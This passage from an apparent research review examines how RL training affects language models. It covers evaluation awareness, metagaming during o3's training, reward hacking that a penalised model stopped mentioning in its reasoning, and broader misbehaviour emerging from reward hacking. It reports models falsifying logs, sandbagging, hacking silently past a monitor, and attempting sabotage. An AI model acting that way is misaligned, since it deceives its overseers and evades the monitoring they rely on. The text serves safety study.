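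In four pairs of a base model and an RL-trained model, this steering recovered about 76% of the gain on three mathematics tests, although it affected only 5% to 12% of tokens. With random directions, which were tested on two pairs, the steered model did worse than the base model alone. With the right directions but randomly chosen categories, steering recovered only 20% to 28% of the gain.

Steering recovered only about 8% of the distilled models' gain on average. The abstract's figure of 11% matches the published table only if the average includes QwQ-32B, a model trained by imitation and then RL. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that imitation can teach new kinds of step, while RL mainly teaches a model when to use the ones it has. They acknowledge that their method may simply be worse at finding directions for distilled models.

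Steering also recovered less of the gain on harder problems. For the 32-billion-parameter RL pair, it recovered 94% on GSM8K but 60% on MATH-500, where the steered model scored 81.8% and the trained one 95.8%. Some of the recovered gain may have little to do with reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter base model scored slightly lower on GSM8K than the 7-billion-parameter one, so the prompt or unfinished answers may have lowered its score.

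As in the token-borrowing experiment, the trained model runs alongside and supplies the timing, which is what RL is supposed to have taught. Most of the gain on MATH-500 is probably sharpening, because these base models already solved between 27% and 64% of the problems in a single attempt, though good timing could still be a substantial skill. Repeating the steering on problems that the base model fails in a thousand attempts would be more informative, because success there would mean that the base model could carry out every step and lacked only the timing.

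## Do evaluation awareness and misaligned behaviour emerge during reinforcement learning?

Developers report that RL changes how models behave as well as how many problems they solve. Some models begin to write that they are probably being tested, which researchers call verbalised evaluation awareness. Others start to cheat, deceive users or get round restrictions. Safety researchers call such behaviour misaligned, meaning it departs from what developers and users intend.

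Claims about evaluation awareness and misaligned behaviour are harder to test than claims about mathematics. An AIME problem has one right answer, but people can disagree about whether a sentence shows evaluation awareness, and researchers usually use another language model as the judge. A constant error rate can't make a curve rise, but a changing one can, and the judge's error rate may change as the model's style changes during RL. A model may also stop writing about tests while still responding to them, in which case the curve falls even though the behaviour stays the same.

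In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) distinguish a model's capability, what it can do, from its propensity, what it tends to do. Most large models can lie or answer badly on request, so the worry is usually how often they do it unasked. If RL makes a model mention tests in one answer in five instead of one in fifty, that is sharpening and may involve no new ability, but it could still change the result of a safety test.

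### Lessons from ape-language research

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Observers took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" had 16 signs but only repeated "give", "orange", "me", "eat" and "you" in no particular order.

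Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has weak or unclear theory, and exaggerates what its results mean.

Their example of an anecdote is the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA and pretended to be blind. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing. A study of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, had poor controls. Its models underperformed when researchers instructed them to, which could just mean that models follow instructions.

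The complaint about theory concerns scenarios that give a model two conflicting goals, such as finishing a task and shutting down. If the model wavers between them, researchers may interpret this as resistance to shutdown. But it might waver in the same way if one instruction told it to recommend a certain dessert and another said a different dessert was better. Summerfield and colleagues also consider it an exaggeration to say that models "know" when they are being evaluated just because they can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. A network can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

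Most of these examples come from tests of finished models. Giving the same scenario to successive checkpoints partly addresses the concern that the scenario is leading, because an unchanged scenario can't by itself explain a rise. But RL may make a model better at picking up hints in a prompt, and a leading scenario would then produce a rising curve.

### Metagaming during the training of o3

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examined part of the RL training of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. This part came before any safety training and was meant only to improve the model's capabilities. Over this period, the share of alignment-test answers in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment scenarios. Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI, and Schoen works at Apollo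 Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured a broader behaviour they call metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the scenario. In one scenario, the model answers a survey privately and then has to give a safety board a copy of its answers. A late checkpoint wrote that the board couldn't check, but that "some 'hidden evaluation'" might compare the two versions. Such reasoning counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about who is checking or what earns a reward.

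The study is valuable mostly for its controls. On difficult engineering tasks, mentions of alignment tests stayed at zero throughout the run, so RL did not teach the model to write such remarks everywhere, and the judge was not flagging answers at random. This is a fairly weak test, because engineering tasks contain little that resembles an alignment test. The broader measure, metagaming, rose on both kinds of task. The simplest interpretation is that the model wrote more about grading in general and mentioned alignment where the scenario suggested it.

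A better control reverses the incentive. In the standard version of a sandbagging test, the model learns that scoring above a threshold will block its deployment, while in the reversed version, scoring below the threshold will. The model is told in both versions that it is being evaluated. The rate of evaluation awareness rose significantly during training only in the standard version, across many possible definitions of the term, so the model was not just getting better at repeating what the prompt had told it. But the reversed version also removes the conflict between scoring well and being deployed. Adding a version in which the score has no consequences would help show whether the threat to deployment matters, or just the conflict between goals.

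Longer reasoning could also explain a rise in metagaming, as it could for DeepSeek's count of reflection words. Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked for this in a scenario where the model has to log readings that exceed a required threshold and is under pressure to falsify them. Metagaming rose steadily there, while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant.

Some words also changed meaning during the run. Early checkpoints rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator", while later ones used them more often, and more of the uses referred to something outside the scenario, such as a grader. A simple word count would have combined these two changes, and a word list drawn up at the start would probably have missed the terms altogether. The researchers needed extensive manual review to find them. Such review makes the measurement more complete, but it also brings back the risk Terrace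 exposed, because people looking for hidden references to graders may find too many. Having readers label the excerpts without knowing which checkpoint they came from would guard against this.

The study reports rates as well as transcripts, which addresses the complaint about anecdotes well, and its reversed incentive is the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. Its definition of metagaming also seems wise, because it avoids some of the mentalistic language by not requiring anyone to decide whether the model "believes" it is in a test. When the researchers tried to push the model's internal activity towards "evaluation" or "deployment", the results were mixed. In some tests, a push in either direction removed the misaligned actions.

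### What the metagaming study leaves open

The evidence suggests that RL changed the model's propensity to mention being tested, rather than its ability to recognise tests. When researchers showed the model transcripts from real use and from tests, its accuracy at telling them apart did not improve significantly over the same stretch of training. A footnote in OpenAI's version of the post tentatively draws the same conclusion. The 2% starting rate of such mentions also suggests that RL sharpened an existing behaviour, if those mentions were genuine and not errors by the judge.

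More metagaming did not always come with more misbehaviour. In the survey scenario, the rate of misaligned actions went up and down during training but ended close to where it began. In many of the other alignment scenarios, however, the rate rose or stayed high.

It is also unclear which part of training caused the rise. Schoen and Nitishinskaya saw similar increases in more recent RL runs, so luck in a single run is an unlikely explanation. But they report no comparison run with a different reward or set of tasks. A run with random rewards, which other researchers have used in mathematics, would show whether the rise depends on what the reward measures.

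The changes after this stage are even harder to interpret because they differed by scenario. OpenAI gave the model alignment training before releasing it. In the log scenario, metagaming then fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of answers, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the sandbagging scenario, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a third scenario, with an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

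Schoen and Nitishinskaya give two explanations for the apparent success in the log result. The model may have learned to record the readings honestly for the right reasons, or it may have learned not to write about oversight while still adjusting its behaviour to it. Reading the model's reasoning can't show which explanation is correct, but testing its actions might. Researchers could vary how closely somebody appears to be watching, in ways the model would notice, and compare how often it falsifies the log. If falsification returned only when nobody seemed to be watching, the good behaviour would depend on oversight, whatever the model wrote.

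The rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use. The researchers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal programming sessions, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These two figures come from different models and aren't comparable with each other, but both are far below the rates in the alignment scenarios, which researchers had designed to tempt the model.

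### Why RL might favour reasoning about rewards

Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that metagaming may help a model earn high rewards in many different settings. The post *Physics of RL* analyses this idea with a mathematical toy model and hypothesises that more diverse RL makes reward-seeking reasoning more likely to emerge. In the toy model, even reasoning that is very rare at the start can dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. The boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

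The length of the plateau under plain policy gradient gives a rough idea of why. A habit that starts with probability p takes about 1/p units of time to become common. Suppose a trick that works in only one environment starts at 1%, so it takes about 100 units. Reasoning about the grader starts at 0.01%, so it would take about 10,000 units in one environment. But if it helps equally in N environments and they all strengthen the same habit, it takes only about 10,000/N units. With more than 100 environments, reasoning about the grader becomes common before the local trick does. If it started ten times rarer, it would need ten times as many environments, so the number of environments needed plotted against the starting probability is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

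This calculation leaves out competition between habits and assumes that reasoning about the grader earns more reward. If honest work earns just as much, RL should not favour reasoning about the grader. Developers could test the hypothesis's prediction that metagaming should increase with the variety of training environments when the amount of training stays the same. Such a test would address the complaint about theory better than more transcripts would.

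Van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, have begun to directly measure the pressures during training that make a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces a formal framework for identifying these pressures.

### Evaluation awareness at every stage of training

OpenAI doesn't publish o3's checkpoints, so outsiders can't check what the model did before this stretch of RL. The Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints from all the training stages of its OLMo 3 models. An earlier study by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that verbalised evaluation awareness nearly doubled between OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1. This comparison is useful because, according to their developers, the two models share the same data and differ only in about three additional weeks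 of RLVR.

In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) also looked at the earlier stages of training. They used 444 prompts from five safety benchmarks, most of them harmful requests or attempts to trick a model into complying with one. Each checkpoint answered every prompt eight times, giving 3,552 answers per checkpoint, and a language model judged whether the written reasoning raised the possibility of a test.

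Supervised fine-tuning on worked answers followed pre-training. The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of answers to prefer one over the other, and RLVR came after DPO.

| Stage | Evaluation awareness in the model's answers | Evaluation awareness in the training answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | About 1.2% of the written reasoning at the end | Not measured |
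| Supervised fine-tuning | High, with a mild decline during the stage | 21% |
| DPO | Much lower | 8% in preferred answers, 1.6% in rejected ones |
| RLVR | Rises again, by about half on average | The model's own answers, which are unpublished |

The figures for the training answers come from 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the supervised and the DPO data.

The model had already learned to write remarks showing evaluation awareness during supervised fine-tuning, and DPO had then suppressed them. RL made this existing habit more common, and part of the rise may have been a return to a tendency that DPO had only covered up. Someone who saw only the RLVR stage might conclude that RL had created evaluation awareness, because the rate shows a steady-looking climb from a low starting point. o3's evaluation awareness could also predate RL, but without the earlier checkpoints, nobody outside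 OpenAI can tell whether its 2% was a first appearance or a low point after earlier, higher rates.

The supervised answers came from DeepSeek-R1, so OLMo learned the habit by imitating a model that had itself gone through RL. Tracing the habit in OLMo shows that it did not first come from OLMo's own RL, but DeepSeek-R1 may still have learned it through RL.

The fall during DPO is puzzling, because the preferred answers mentioned tests more often than the rejected ones, which should have made the model mention them more. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the model learned from the many preferred answers that didn't mention tests. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. Repeating DPO with pairs whose two answers mention tests equally often would show whether the difference matters. The datasets they examined are also named for the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo, while the RL checkpoints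 come from the 32-billion-parameter version, so the percentages may not exactly describe the larger model's training data.

During RLVR, awareness rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5 on Fortress, the benchmark with the most realistic prompts, and by about 1.5 on average. Because the eight answers to a prompt resemble one another, Bharadwaj and Kirk treat each data point as worth only about 200 independent answers. At that sample size, a doubling from 3% to 6% on one benchmark would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points and could easily be chance. The combined evidence for a rise is stronger because awareness increased on all five benchmarks, and the smaller fluctuations largely coincided across the ten checkpoints.

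### Does noticing a test change the answer?

The Goodfire and AI Security Institute study found that models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often when their answers mentioned a possible test. If awareness causes the refusals, safety tests overstate how safely a model behaves in ordinary use. But the link may not be causal, because some requests are both more likely to look like a test and more likely to be refused.

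Suppose a benchmark has 100 blatant requests and 100 ambiguous ones. The model refuses 90% of the blatant requests and 20% of the ambiguous ones, whether or not it mentions a test. It mentions a test in half of its answers to the blatant requests and in 5% of its answers to the ambiguous ones. The model then refuses in 84% of the answers that mention a test and 44% of those that don't, even though mentioning a test doesn't change the refusal rate for either kind of request.

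Bharadwaj and Kirk therefore took the Fortress prompts for which some of the eight answers mentioned a test and others didn't, and compared the refusal rates of the two groups within each prompt. The gap varied a lot between checkpoints, but it seemed to grow during RLVR and showed no clear trend during supervised fine-tuning. This is weak evidence that RL makes models adjust their behaviour to tests, because few prompts produce both kinds of answer and each has only eight answers to compare.

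Even if a model reliably refused the same prompt more often when its reasoning mentioned a test, the direction of cause would be uncertain. A model already heading for a refusal may be more likely to add that the request looks like a test, just as it may be more likely to write "wait" when an attempt is going badly. Researchers could take half-finished reasoning, add or delete the remark about a test, and let the model continue. If deleting the remark made refusals rarer, it would have been causing some of them.

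The OLMo study does well by the standard Summerfield and colleagues set. It counts behaviour across a fixed set of prompts, compares every training stage, controls for the prompt, and publishes its transcripts and judging instructions so that others can check the labels. It is weakest on theory, because it can't yet explain why RLVR raises evaluation awareness. Bharadwaj and Kirk also caution that leading companies train their models quite differently.

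### A penalty that made cheating harder to see

A falling curve can mislead as much as a rising one. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The model could avoid part of the penalty by not writing about its shortcuts.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows that words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while features of the solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

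If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the figures work out as follows for every 100 hacks at the start.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks without any mention | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

Openly mentioned hacks would have fallen by only about a tenth, while silent ones would have become four times as common. Most of the 61% fall in words about hacking must then have another explanation. The model may have used fewer of these words per hack, or fewer in answers where it didn't hack. A developer who plotted only the words would have thought the problem had more than halved.

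Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning. In that run, the amount of writing about hacks stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the first run. Whether the penalty also caused the rise in hacking is less certain, since models often learn to hack more as RL goes on. The run was also small and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Still, this is one of the better examples of what Summerfield and colleagues ask for, with counts, a comparison run and a clear mechanism that predicts the result. RL made the punished words rarer but left the unpunished behaviour in place, and this explanation doesn't require any claim that the model wanted to hide something.

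The effect also appears outside Google's set-up. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Cloud (2026) found that penalties based on an imperfect monitor led models to hack in ways that the monitor missed. Cloud's proposed remedy keeps the monitor out of the reward. Answers that the monitor flags still train the model, but the changes they cause go into separate, added parameters, which the developer later removes. In models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, this reduced or stopped the unintended behaviour and kept the improvement on the intended tasks.

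Even without such penalties, models may more often fail to mention that they recognise a test. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that RL can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI expects monitoring through that reasoning to get harder as models become more capable. Future curves of verbalised awareness could therefore level off or fall while models respond to tests as much as before.

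### From reward hacking to wider misbehaviour

In the Google run, hacking stayed within the training tasks. A more serious possibility is that a model that learns to exploit its grader will also misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Its researchers gave a pre-trained model information about ways to cheat, either through extra training documents or in the prompt, then ran RL on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training environments. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and attempt sabotage, none of which the RL tasks required.

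In a comparison run where the researchers prevented the model from cheating during RL, the wider misbehaviour did not develop, so training on programming tasks was not enough to cause it. In another run, they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique Anthropic calls inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but the misbehaviour no longer spread to other situations. Because the model cheated both with and without this instruction, the result suggests that the difference came from the context in which it learned to cheat, rather than the cheating itself.

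The researchers told the model about the cheating methods and chose tasks where they would work, so it didn't have to discover the cheating by itself. That is a reasonable way to study what follows once a model has learned to cheat, since waiting for it to happen by chance could take a very long time. But the study can't show how often ordinary RL would lead to the same result. The words "natural" and "production" in the title therefore suggest more than it shows, and the complaint about exaggerated interpretation is partly justified here.

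Other researchers question whether inoculation prompting removes the misbehaviour. The model trains with a prompt that permits cheating, so it might learn to misbehave only when something in the conversation resembles its training. The tests usually leave this prompt out and could miss such behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide misalignment behind triggers of this kind, and Riché and nielsrolf raised a similar concern about inoculation prompting in February 2026. Rerunning the tests with parts of the training prompt restored would help to show whether the misbehaviour is gone or still appears when triggered. The objection weakens the claim that inoculation works, but it doesn't cast doubt on the misbehaviour that appeared without inoculation.

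Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran two sets of Anthropic's tests during their study of o3 and found no misaligned behaviour. This is compatible with the wider misbehaviour that Anthropic found, because successful reward hacking, the supposed cause, was very rare in that stretch of o3's training. The results suggest that metagaming can increase without such misbehaviour, and that developers should measure the two separately.

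Good behaviour can apparently spread too. In another study, OpenAI used RL to train models in traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations, then tested them on more than 50 independent benchmarks. On over 80% of these, the models did better than one trained with the same amount of computation but without the focus on these traits, so extra training alone can't explain the improvement. If narrow RL can spread both good and bad behaviour, a developer can't judge its effects from the training tasks alone, and needs a matched comparison run to tell which part of the training caused them.
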